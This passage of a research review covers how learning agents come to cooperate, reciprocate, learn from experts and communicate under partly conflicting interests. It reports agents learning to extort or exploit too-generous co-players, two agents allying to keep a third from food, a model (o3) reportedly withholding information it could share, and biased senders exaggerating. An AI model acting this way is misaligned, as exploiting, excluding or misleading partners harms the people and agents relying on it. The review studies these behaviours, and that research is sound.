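These runs form a curriculum that starts with fixed strategies, continues with a frozen agent that adapts, and ends with another extorter. The researchers ran the stages in this order to test each step of their explanation separately. Their main result did not need this order, because those learners faced a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners throughout training. For A2C, the mixture was also more reliable than the staged training, probably because the fixed strategies never left the pool, so the learners had to keep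 adapting and could not end up cooperating with everyone.

The PPI agents' network first learned to predict 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. A2C agents cooperated without this preparation, so it isn't essential.

The researchers saw the proposed mechanism in single episodes from early in the mixed training. Two learners first tried to extort each other, then cooperated more as the episode went on. Learners mostly defected when they recognised a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate as tit-for-tat does.

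The explanation draws on an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds of agent. Naive learners updated their weights often and remembered only the current episode. Learning-aware agents remembered many consecutive episodes, so they could observe how a co-player changed as it learned. They extorted the naive learners. The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other in groups that also contained naive learners, but defected in groups that didn't. In the mixed groups, they too had to infer whom they were playing.

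Meulemans and colleagues conclude that a learning-aware agent needs to train with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. Training with naive learners teaches it that its actions can change how others behave later, which gives it a way out of mutual defection. Other learning-aware agents are harder to extort, which pushes it from extortion towards cooperation. Weis's agents fill both roles because they adapt quickly within an episode and slowly through weight updates. This makes training simpler than in earlier methods, such as Advantage Alignment, that build an assumption about how co-players learn into the learning rule.

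Mutual extortion can lead to low rewards, even among agents that are learning. Meulemans and colleagues also studied LOLA, an older method in which each agent chooses its update by anticipating several of its co-player's learning steps. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, each learned to extort an imagined future co-player that had little in common with the real one, and both earned low rewards. The result improved when the agents also responded to their co-player's current policy.

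*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for evolving populations, in which successful strategies spread, rather than for agents that learn individually. It reports that extorters are unsuccessful except in very small populations, and that selection replaces them with more generous strategies. As extorters spread, they meet each other more often, which makes them less successful.

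### The limits of the mixed pool

Weis's agents cooperate when a co-player's responses make it worthwhile, and for the same reason they exploit anyone who is too generous. If a co-player always cooperates, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the best reply is to defect in every round and take 2 points while the co-player loses 1. Some random fixed strategies come close to this, and training rewards the learner for exploiting them. The agents therefore acquire the skill of recognising who reciprocates and a disposition to cooperate only with those who do. This protects them from defectors, but it would be a poor way to treat a trusting person.

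All of Weis's results also come from one game. Meulemans and colleagues tested their earlier method in a second game, CleanUp-lite, where two agents earn points by collecting apples. Apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean, but an agent can't collect apples while cleaning it. Each agent can also zap the other, which freezes it for a while. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more evenly, zapped each other less and earned more points than agents trained with the comparison methods. This makes it more plausible that mutual shaping works beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the method still relied on dividing agents into naive and learning-aware learners.

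A designer might also struggle to create a suitable pool in a richer game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five probabilities can describe any strategy that remembers one round. Strategies for a shared kitchen or a negotiation can't be described so briefly, and ones made of random actions would rarely reward a co-player for cooperating. The pool would probably need trained agents with varied habits, as in the Overcooked experiments. Some of them would also need to reciprocate, because otherwise the learner would gain nothing by looking for agents that do.

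Network size also matters. Every episode lasted exactly 100 rounds, and a known last round undermines cooperation between players who reason backwards from it. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a good enough approximation of an open-ended game for their small networks, which had 128 units. A larger model might learn to count the rounds, defect at the end and then start defecting earlier. A random stopping time would reduce this risk.

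Of the two altered versions of the training, the one without fixed strategies gives less clear evidence, because the researchers also changed how they prepared the PPI agents. They replaced the games between fixed strategies with sequences of random actions, and the PPI agents may have defected partly because they lacked the original preparation. The A2C agents never had this preparation, so their return to defection is better evidence that the pool itself matters. The researchers also searched for good A2C settings for each experiment, so it is unclear how easily cooperation would appear with other settings.

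Meulemans told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that developers could train language-model agents in a similar way by varying the co-players' instructions, weights or underlying policies. The agents in the experiment were small networks trained only on this game, although the article describes them as language models. A pretrained language model already adapts in context, and its training data includes text about tit-for-tat, so it would start from a very different point.

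### Randomising who shares whose reward

A designer can also leave the co-players as they are and vary how much each agent gains from the others' success. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs, where a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator −0.5. Each agent now receives a share 1 − *w* of its own payoff plus a share *w* of its co-player's:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
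|---|---:|---:|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 | 2*w* − 0.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5 − 2*w* | 0 |

If the co-player cooperates, cooperating is better when 1 > 1.5 − 2*w*. If the co-player defects, cooperating is better when 2*w* − 0.5 > 0. Both conditions simplify to *w* > 1/4, so above that value an agent does better by cooperating whatever its co-player does.

A fixed, high *w* therefore has the same weakness as the summed rewards discussed earlier. The agent has no reason to track its co-player's moves, so it learns to cooperate unconditionally and is easy to exploit when the designer restores the original payoffs.

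*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) avoids this by drawing new shares for every episode and giving the agents unreliable information about them. This method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), leaves the rules of the game unchanged.

At the start of an episode, the software divides the agents into random groups, some of which may contain only one agent. An agent on its own keeps its whole reward. In a larger group, each agent's reward is a weighted sum of all the members' payoffs, including its own. The software draws each weight at random between 0 and 1, then scales each agent's weights to add up to 1. An agent's reward may therefore depend more on a teammate's payoff than on its own.

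When there are two agents, they are in separate groups in half of the episodes. Baker's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each agent 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. An agent therefore does better by always cooperating if *w* is above 1/3, and an agent in a group of two has a three-quarters chance of having a *w* this high. Unconditional cooperation is thus the better choice for an agent in three-eighths of episodes. In the rest, the better choice depends on how the co-player will respond.

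Agents see a noisy version of all the weights, including those that link other agents to one another. The software adds a random error to each weight. It draws the typical size of that error separately for each agent and each relationship, so one agent may know almost exactly how two rewards are linked while another has little idea. An agent knows how unreliable its own information is, but not what its co-players have seen.

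The original game, with no sharing and no errors, is one of many cases that can occur in training. Baker could therefore test the agents in it without further training, by giving each agent its own payoff and accurately telling it that it shared nothing.

### Why uncertainty can teach reciprocity

As a simplified example of the noise's effect, suppose that two agents with the payoffs in the table share rewards equally in half of the episodes and not at all in the other half, and only one of them knows which case applies. Cooperating raises the uninformed agent's reward by half a point when they share and lowers it by half a point when they don't, so always cooperating and always defecting are equally good on average.

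But the informed agent has a reason to cooperate when they share and, at least at first, to defect when they don't. Its moves therefore carry information that the uninformed agent lacks. By copying them, the uninformed agent gains half a point a round when they share and, after the opening rounds, loses nothing when they don't. It learns this strategy, tit-for-tat, as a way of finding out whether they share. The same logic applies when one partner knows the task and the other has to follow its lead.

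Once some agents respond in this way, cooperation can benefit even a selfish agent. It gives up half a point by cooperating, but if the co-player copies the move, it gets 1.5 points more in the next round. Reciprocity therefore remains useful when the designer stops sharing rewards. Reciprocity also makes cooperation in the first round a less reliable sign of shared interests, so agents have to keep watching their co-players after that. Baker notes that economists had found a similar effect in theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end, rational players may cooperate for much of the game if each thinks the other might reciprocate or like cooperating.

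### Reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Baker's first experiment, training episodes had a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round, and test episodes lasted ten rounds. Agents trained only on their own payoffs learned to defect, although the chance of meeting again was high enough to sustain cooperation. Agents trained with RUSP cooperated with copies of themselves, and those trained with more noise learned to do so sooner.

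Baker then compared how often these agents defected against a co-player that always defected and one that always cooperated. They defected more against the first, so they were not unconditional cooperators. They also differed from agents that only look for the best reply, because a selfish agent in the original game gains by exploiting a co-player that always cooperates. Training may have encouraged Baker's agents to cooperate more with cooperators because a co-player's cooperation often indicated that the two agents' rewards were linked.

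Further experiments changed how the agents' information differed. They led to clearly different behaviour in the original game:

| Information during training | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own noise level and its own errors | Cooperation and the strongest reciprocity |
| Both have the same noise level but different errors | Cooperation, often even with a steady defector |
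| Both have the same noise level and the same errors | Mutual defection |

If both agents have the same errors, neither knows anything about their relationship that the other doesn't. Both are still very uncertain, but neither can reduce that uncertainty by watching the other. The table therefore supports Baker's view that the information asymmetry matters, rather than noise as such.

Reciprocity also depended on how rewards were shared. It never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and all agents knew who was on which team. These conditions resemble ordinary team training, in which an agent can safely cooperate with every teammate and oppose everyone else. More varied shares and more noise made reciprocity appear sooner. In this comparison, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against a steady defector than against a steady cooperator, which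 is a low threshold for ten rounds.

The method also depended on the mix of co-players. In training, each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself, and without these replacements reciprocity was much less stable. The earlier versions keep learners meeting both cooperators and defectors. Varied co-players therefore matter for Baker's agents as well as Weis's, even though the randomised rewards serve part of the purpose that random strategies serve in Weis's pool.

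### Reputations and alliances

Reciprocity can extend to agents that have never met if they can observe one another. Baker tested this with three agents. In each round, two chosen at random played while the third watched. In one test, a trained agent watched until the last round, then played for the first time against a co-player that either always cooperated or always defected. It defected far more often against the defector. Agents trained without sharing, or with sharing but without noise, never learned to distinguish the two.

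In a harder test, two trained agents, A and B, first played together. B then played against an agent that always defected, and finally A chose how to treat B and the defector. A should have cooperated with B and defected against the defector. In some runs, agents in A's position cooperated up to 60% more with their former partner than with the defector, but they often made mistakes. They did well only when training included noise and frequent practice with earlier versions of themselves. Baker later found that reputations emerged much more reliably if training also included agents that gained from another's losses.

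Reputation helps agents decide whom to work with. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out the round. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gains 1. An agent can therefore gain by changing partners. If Alice leaves Bob to pair with Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice earns 3 points instead of 2, and Bob loses 2.

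Selfishly trained agents formed no teams and earned nothing. RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode, especially after training with high noise. The random groups during training also helped. Teams were less stable when Baker had every agent share some reward with every other, perhaps because the agents had less practice telling group members from outsiders.

The other team experiment, Oasis, was a physical simulation in which three agents needed food to stay alive, but there was only enough for two. They could attack one another, and an agent that died lost 100 points and returned after a pause. RUSP agents died less often and earned more on average than selfishly trained ones. With high noise in training, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance and kept the third away from the food.

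Here two agents cooperate at the expense of a third. Nobody had assigned the teams, so the agents had to choose an ally and resist turning on it when it was weak. Hide-and-seek didn't require this skill because its teams were fixed. But a method that teaches agents to form alliances can also teach them to exclude others, and a higher average reward doesn't show how unevenly the losses are distributed.

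Baker regards the Oasis results as preliminary. Agents trained in fixed teams, two against one, controlled the food more consistently than the RUSP agents did, so the RUSP agents had not learned to use their alliances as well as they could. A thousand training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. All the experiments used small groups, and larger groups would make it harder to work out whose action benefited whom.

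Noise was unimportant in two other games: Harvest, in which apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, and Cleanup, on which CleanUp-lite is based. Agents trained with random but accurately known reward shares earned high total rewards in both. However, reciprocity and unconditional generosity can both produce high total rewards, so these agents may have remained easy to exploit.

### Deciding what agents should know

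Both methods hide facts about a co-player but leave its behaviour visible. Agents need to see that behaviour because they can't reward cooperation or punish defection that they don't observe. In the three-player game, for instance, agents could form reputations only because the onlooker saw each round and could tell the players apart.

The choice between the two methods depends partly on what the designer can control. Weis's method requires co-players with suitably varied strategies but leaves everyone's rewards unchanged. Baker's method can use the rewards of any game and doesn't require a library of strategies, but the designer must be able to change those rewards for every agent in training, which would be difficult if the co-players were people or belonged to other companies. The type of cooperation also differs, because Weis's agents have an incentive to exploit unconditional cooperators,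 while some of Baker's agents learned to cooperate with them in return.

Information that is missing in training may become available later. An agent working for a company will often know who its co-player is, which model the co-player runs on or whose interests it represents. Weis's comparison shows that learners defect if they have labels throughout training, but not what happens if they receive labels only after training. Baker's agents continued to cooperate when they had accurate information that they shared no reward, though their training could include this case. Even so, Baker observed that agents generally did better in such tests if their inputs marked this correct information as unreliable.

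A designer who expects co-players to be labelled in deployment could include labels in some training episodes and vary the proportion. Tests with false labels would then show whether the agent still pays attention to what its co-player does. If it cooperates with a defector labelled as a friend, or attacks a cooperator labelled as a rival, it is relying on the label instead of the co-player's behaviour.

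## Learning from a better-informed partner

In the experiments on hidden information, agents had to work out what kind of co-player they had. A designer can instead hide facts about the task from one agent, such as the goal or the right route, so that it has to learn them from a better-informed co-player.

### An expert who knows the route

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents to learn from an expert in simulated 3D worlds. Each world contains several coloured spheres, which a player has to visit repeatedly in a particular order or its reverse. Entering the next correct sphere earns 1 point and entering a wrong one loses 1. The software picks a new order for every episode and doesn't reveal it to the learner. The expert is a scripted bot that is given the order and follows it.

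With five spheres, a random guess at the order is correct only one time in 12, and wandering from sphere to sphere is worse than doing nothing. After the first sphere, two of the other four are correct because both directions count, so a random choice gains nothing on average. Once the player has chosen a direction, only one of the other four is correct, and a random choice loses half a point on average.

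Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted agents to pick up the route from the expert through in-context learning and keep to it after the expert had left. They call this cultural transmission, and they measure it by comparing an agent's scores in three versions of the same task. Let *F* be its score with the expert present throughout, *H* its score when the expert leaves halfway, *S* its score alone, and *E* the expert's own score. Then

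transmission = ½ × (*F* − *S*)/*E* + ½ × (*H* − *S*)/*E*.

Suppose the expert scores 40. An agent that can only follow gets 40, 20 and 0 in the three versions, so its transmission is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route gets 40, 40 and 0, so its transmission is 1. An agent that finds the order by itself gets 40 every time, so its transmission is 0. A low value can therefore mean either that an agent can't learn from others or that it doesn't need to.

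### Why the expert has to come and go

If the expert stays in view for the whole episode, an agent can earn all 40 points by following it, and remembering the route adds nothing. If the expert disappears for half the episode, following earns 20 points and remembering the route can earn another 20. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore used expert dropout, which hides the expert and brings it back at random moments during training.

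Agents that always had the expert in view improved faster at first than agents trained with expert dropout, but could not continue once the expert left. The best agent trained with dropout kept scoring well for several 900-step periods after the expert left, although each of its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. Agents that never had an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether, as expected given the losses from random visits, and scored nothing.

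Memory and attention were just as necessary. The score fell to zero when the researchers replaced the network's memory with ordinary layers of the same size, and also when they removed an extra training task, predicting the expert's position relative to the agent. Without that task, agents treated the expert as background noise. Each of these comparisons averages ten training runs. The Overcooked learner of Zhang and colleagues also depended on a prediction task, so reward alone may not be enough to make a learner attend to a useful partner.

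### Keeping the expert useful

Even with dropout, an agent may stop learning from the expert if the tasks stay the same. In a small, empty world with four spheres, agents first explored with little success, then followed the expert, then remembered its route. Finally, they learned to find the correct order themselves by trying spheres, and transmission fell back towards 0 while their scores kept rising. They did better than the expert, which wasted time by going through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

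This is a success for a designer who only wants agents to solve the task, and it depended on the expert, because agents trained alone never learned to experiment. But it removes the reason to learn from others. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the study, says that agents keep learning from the expert only if there is information asymmetry, meaning that the expert still knows something the agent can't easily find out for itself.

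The researchers maintained this gap with automatic domain randomisation, a curriculum that widens the range of tasks as the agent improves. The curriculum controlled seven settings, including the size of the world, the number of obstacles, the expert's speed and how often the expert disappeared. The software widened a setting's range when transmission at the edge of that range rose above 0.85, and narrowed it when transmission there fell below 0.75. Scores would have been a poor guide because they drop in larger worlds, where trips take longer, even if the agent learns just as well from the expert.

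Two further comparisons tested the curriculum itself. Agents that faced the hardest settings from the start hardly learned, and agents that trained on an even mixture of the whole range from the start reached only half the transmission of those with the adaptive curriculum. This is better evidence that order helps than the Overcooked experiments, because the mixture covered the same range of settings and mainly lacked the gradual expansion.

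### New worlds and a human demonstrator

In the final tests in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the expert was a recording of a research team member who played each task knowing the correct order. One representative agent reached a transmission of 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres, although it had trained only with scripted experts and only on games with other numbers of spheres. Transmission was lower with five spheres.

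An agent might also do better alongside a partner without learning from it. To rule this out, the researchers ran 1,000 trials in which a scripted expert demonstrated one of two directions around the circuit, both of which earn the same reward. Every full circuit the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

In worlds with many obstacles and very rough terrain, both beyond the training range, the agent could follow the expert but not remember the route. The same happened with six spheres when the route crossed itself many times. Although the agent had never trained with a clumsy expert, it still remembered the route when up to 30% of the expert's movement was noise, and it could follow at 50%.

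The evidence on human partners is thin. It comes from one person, who was recorded and so couldn't react to the agent or get in its way. The agent may also have memorised a path through the world rather than the order of the spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves, which would show which of the two it had memorised.

### Teaching a partner who shares the reward

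The expert in those worlds was not trying to teach anyone. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained the informed agent as well and gave both agents the same reward. The agents move on a grid of 25 cells with ten objects of two kinds. In each ten-step episode, the pair earns 1 point for each object of the target kind and loses 1 for each of the other kind. Only one agent, the principal, sees which kind is the target. The assistant has to infer it from the principal's movements, because the agents can't send messages and the researchers withhold the rewards until the episode ends.

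The researchers compared this arrangement with three others, first with free movement and then with a penalty of 0.4 whenever the principal moved:

| Joint reward | Free movement | Principal pays to move |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both agents see the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Only the principal sees it | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Only the principal sees it, assistant has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal works alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |

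The assistant's ignorance lowered the pair's score only slightly. When moving carried a high penalty, the principal left nearly all the collecting to the assistant, which earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. The assistant also learned to treat the principal's standing still as a signal.

The agents communicated differently depending on what each could see or know. When they could see only the neighbouring cells, the assistant went along with the principal until a move revealed the target, then set off on its own. In another version, with a single object, the assistant knew the target in half of the episodes, but the principal couldn't tell which half. The principal received a penalty of 0.1 for moving, so volunteering the answer would often have been a waste. The assistant learned to ask by stepping into the principal's view, and the principal answered by moving one step closer only if the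 object was worth collecting. The agents received no direct reward for questions, but asking became useful because the principal didn't know when its help was needed.

Ten people then took the principal's place. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with an assistant, compared with 4.6 when assistants played with the principals they had trained with. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. The other games averaged 4.7 points, which implies that pairs with a mistaken assistant averaged roughly half a point, far less than a person earned alone. Woodward and colleagues attribute the mistakes to habits that assistants and principals had developed together. In one of the earlier versions, for example, both agents tended to start in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. The researchers suggest training each assistant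 with a population of principals, which is similar to the remedy for private conventions in Overcooked.

### Language models with half the clues

Language models don't have to invent signals, but they still have to decide what to say. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements: the message format must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must pick out what is relevant, and the receiver must use it correctly.

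Models often exchange information poorly without special training. In *MT-PingEval* (2026), Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues tested models in games where each player has private information. A conversation often worked no better than having one model summarise what it knew and the other act immediately. In *AsymPuzl* (2025), two models see complementary parts of a puzzle. They could simply have told each other everything, but most did not.

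Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, trained models for such a task and varied how they could communicate. Two players put objects into the right bins on a table. Each can reach only part of the table and has only some of the clues, such as that two objects belong in the same row. The researchers trained small open models to imitate solutions by a planning program, then tested them on 300 new puzzles. They also tested a verifier, software that checks four candidate moves against the rules and the known clues and picks the first valid one. With Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, writing out its reasoning, pairs solved the following shares of puzzles:

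| Allowed communication | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volunteering clues and asking for them | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Asking, and answering when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteering clues only | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| None | 38.3% | 54.3% |

Asking for clues helped more than volunteering them. Peng and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because an agent that asks needs to know only what it is missing, while one that volunteers has to guess what its partner is missing. When agents could only volunteer, 79% of the clues they shared were redundant. Pairs also did badly when their abilities didn't match. When one agent could only volunteer clues and the other could only ask and answer, success fell to 41% even with the verifier, because the second agent could share its clues only if asked, and the first couldn't ask.

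However, the highest scores came from agents that didn't communicate at all. Silent pairs running on Llama 3.1 without written reasoning solved 84.7% of the puzzles, or 94.3% with the verifier. They had memorised common sequences of moves and kept trying until objects fitted. Each agent had only some of the clues, but a wrong guess used up only one move, so the agents didn't need each other's knowledge. A designer who wants to train communication has to prevent such shortcuts, just as Bhoopchand and colleagues had to keep their tasks too hard to solve by experimenting alone.

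Thirty people also played with the agents, and the difference between the agents again did not show up in success rates. People solved 92% of puzzles with an agent that could volunteer information and ask questions, and 91% with a silent one, in about the same number of steps. But the silent agent made nearly twice as many rejected placements, and people found it more confusing. They tried to talk to it about three times a game, though it never answered.

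Imitating a planner teaches a model to send the messages the planner would have sent. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning instead. Its environment generates a table of options and ratings, gives each agent some of the ratings, and asks the team to choose the best option. It scores both the messages and each agent's private answer, so it can check whether an agent used the information it received. A designer can vary how many ratings the agents have in common and whether they know who holds a missing one, and could use these settings to build a curriculum from easy to difficult exchanges.

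### Partners who are always right

Designers can thus teach an agent to watch, remember and ask by controlling who knows what, and when. But none of these learners had a partner with a reason to mislead them, and this can lead an agent to trust a partner even when it is wrong. DeepMind's agent followed an expert that went round the spheres in a wrong order, and kept to that order after the expert had left. The network received its latest reward as an input, so the agent could have used the lost points to detect the mistake. However, experts had been nearly perfect in training, so the agent had no reason to learn to doubt them.

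Unreliable information can do harm without bad intent. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with different private information did better when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged only proposed actions. This advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased.

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a mixture of experts, including clumsy ones and ones with different goals, so that an agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. If the experts were unlabelled, the agent would have to check each demonstration against its own rewards, much as Weis's agents had to test each co-player.

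Such a mixture would still provide little evidence about whether an informed agent is willing to help, because DeepMind's expert was a script and in the other experiments an agent succeeded whenever its partner did. Yadav's tests of o3 suggest that a capable model may withhold information even when it loses nothing by sharing. To test willingness in the sphere game, a designer could train the expert too and make each sphere worth less when two players use it. The expert would then lose points by revealing the route, and a learner would have good reason to question whether the route it saw was the real one.

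## Communication channels when interests partly conflict

When interests partly conflict, a listener has to consider what the speaker would gain from being believed. A seller can gain by hiding a car's faults, and a negotiator by misstating the lowest price it would accept. The informed partners in the previous section had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. In the Stag Hunt, one word of cheap talk could persuade a partner to cooperate because both hunters wanted it to be true.

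*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey that compares game theory with reinforcement learning, treats cheap talk as the counterpart of the channels that researchers build into learning agents, where messages don't directly affect rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers mainly ask whether a useful code will emerge from training, while game theorists can work out in advance how much such a code could convey.

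### How much a biased sender can say

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a game between a sender, who has private information, and a receiver, who acts on the sender's message. In a simple version, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants its action to equal that number, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each player loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it wanted, and there is no direct penalty for lying.

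Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the receiver takes every report at face value. A sender that sees 0.4 will report 0.5 and get the action it wants. Once the receiver notices, it subtracts 0.1 from every report. The sender then adds another 0.1, and precise reports soon become worthless.

The sender can still be honest if its messages are vaguer. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The receiver's best action is the middle of the range indicated, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender that sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Below 0.3 it does better with "low", and above 0.3 with "high", so it has no reason to lie. If the dividing line were at 0.5, the actions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a sender that saw 0.45 would want 0.55 and falsely say "high".

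As Dean (2017) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, it is enough to check the dividing lines. At each one, the sender's ideal action must lie halfway between the actions that the two neighbouring messages produce. Working this out makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest interval has length *x*, then *N* intervals cover the whole range when

*Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

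Since *x* has to be above 0, an equilibrium can have *N* distinct messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. The bias therefore limits the vocabulary:

| Bias | Most messages | Intervals | Cut in the receiver's average squared error |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, talk carries nothing, even though the two sides still agree that a higher number calls for a higher action.

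The sender suffers from this too. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.093 if its messages are useless and 0.041 with the two-message code. If it could commit to telling the exact truth, its loss would be 0.01. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does worse because it can't make a credible promise.

The two-message code is only one possible outcome. If the sender sends messages at random, the receiver does best to ignore them, and if the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to stop sending them at random. Economists call this outcome babbling. It matters for training because untrained agents begin by babbling.

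However, agents with differing interests do not always have a reason to lie. In another of Dean's examples, several villagers each gain 1 if all of them hunt, but each has a private cost of hunting that may be slightly above 1. Without talk, nobody hunts, because each doubts that the rest will. If the villagers first say yes or no to hunting, they can all hunt whenever everyone says yes. A villager with a cost above 1 gains nothing by saying yes, so the answers are honest. With five villagers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.1, everyone says yes about 62% of the time.

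### A code that keeps changing

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated the Crawford–Sobel game with two independent reinforcement learners. The learners converged to equilibrium play, and messages became less informative as the bias, the gap between the sender's and receiver's interests, grew. At intermediate biases, the messages carried about as much information as the best or second-best equilibrium allows.

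*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) keeps the learning sender but pairs it with a receiver that always knows the sender's current strategy and responds as well as possible. The simulations use 21 possible numbers and 21 messages. The sender estimates the reward from sending each message for each number, and usually sends the one with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

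With no bias, the sender learned an informative code even if it started by babbling. Small chance differences started the learning. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often for high numbers, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher action. This helps when the number is high and hurts when it is low, so the sender uses the message more selectively, and the receiver responds more strongly. In 1,000 runs that started with babbling, the final code always achieved between 98% and 99.5% of the possible gain.

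No run reached 100%, even when the sender began with perfect honesty. Because the sender sometimes experiments, the receiver can't be sure what any message means and keeps its action closer to the middle. The sender then exaggerates to make up for this caution, which gives the receiver more reason to be cautious. In this setup, the learning process causes some distortion even without a conflict of interest.

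With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the code never settled. The sender used one message for all the highest numbers. For each lower number, it kept switching to the message for a slightly higher one to get a higher action. This left the message for the lowest number unused, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and responded with an action near the middle. That made the message attractive for middling numbers, and the cycle continued. Even so, both sides earned more on average than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

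This advantage depends on the receiver following every change in the code. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver would benefit less from the messages if it learned more slowly than the sender. A new partner, or a person who learned the code last week, would be in that position.

When the researchers reduced the sender's experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always became fully honest if interests agreed, but its payoff fell if they conflicted. The researchers suggest reducing experimentation faster if the designer is unsure which case applies. They also gave each number a literal message and tried two changes: a small penalty for using any other message, and some naive receivers who believed whatever they heard. The overall patterns stayed the same, but the sender favoured the literal meanings.

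### Binding offers and free talk

Cheap talk leaves the receiver free to use the information however it likes. In a negotiation, the parties can also exchange offers that bind them. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared cheap talk with binding offers. Two agents had to divide up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries, and each had private values for the items. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached the turn limit without agreeing, both got nothing. With a fixed limit of ten turns, one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept, so the researchers varied the limit at random between four and ten.

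One channel let the agents see each other's proposals, which became binding once accepted. The other carried cheap talk, non-binding strings of symbols with no built-in meaning. Cao and colleagues trained selfish agents, each rewarded only with the value of its own items, and prosocial agents, each rewarded with the combined value of both agents' items. The table shows the share of the highest possible joint value that the pairs achieved, averaged over 20 training runs.

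| Agents | No channel | Cheap talk only | Both channels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Visible proposals helped the selfish agents, but cheap talk didn't. With cheap talk, they mostly repeated a single symbol, and whichever agent prevailed took everything. In one game with visible proposals, the agents divided five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Both valued peppers at 8, but the first valued cherries at 7 and the second at 3. After several demands, the first agent got one pepper, four cherries and the strawberry, worth 37 to it, and the second got four peppers and a cherry, worth 35. The total was 72 of a possible 77.

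The researchers could predict one prosocial agent's private values from its messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. The other agent's messages revealed little, so the first agent apparently reported its values while the second worked out the division. But most of the difference between selfish and prosocial pairs came from the shared reward. Prosocial agents reached 95% without any channel, perhaps because one agent could take every item it valued, and cheap talk added only four percentage points.

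Cao and colleagues also trained one agent with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. Name tags helped a selfish agent exploit the prosocial ones. When the community had one prosocial agent and only proposals were visible, the selfish agent got 81% of the maximum possible value from that partner without name tags and 96% with them. A community learned to use cheap talk only when a prosocial agent met five other prosocial agents and nobody had name tags. The researchers suspect that agents ignored the messages when they could use name tags to identify their partners.

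### Whether selfish agents can learn to talk

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, reports that plain cheap talk also failed among self-interested agents in social dilemmas that unfold over many steps. It explains that senders may share only what benefits themselves, which gives receivers a reason to stop listening. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), agents in small games with fixed payoffs never learned to communicate, whatever the payoffs were. A simpler explanation for that failure is that the agents had no private facts to report and each could learn from experience what the other would do.

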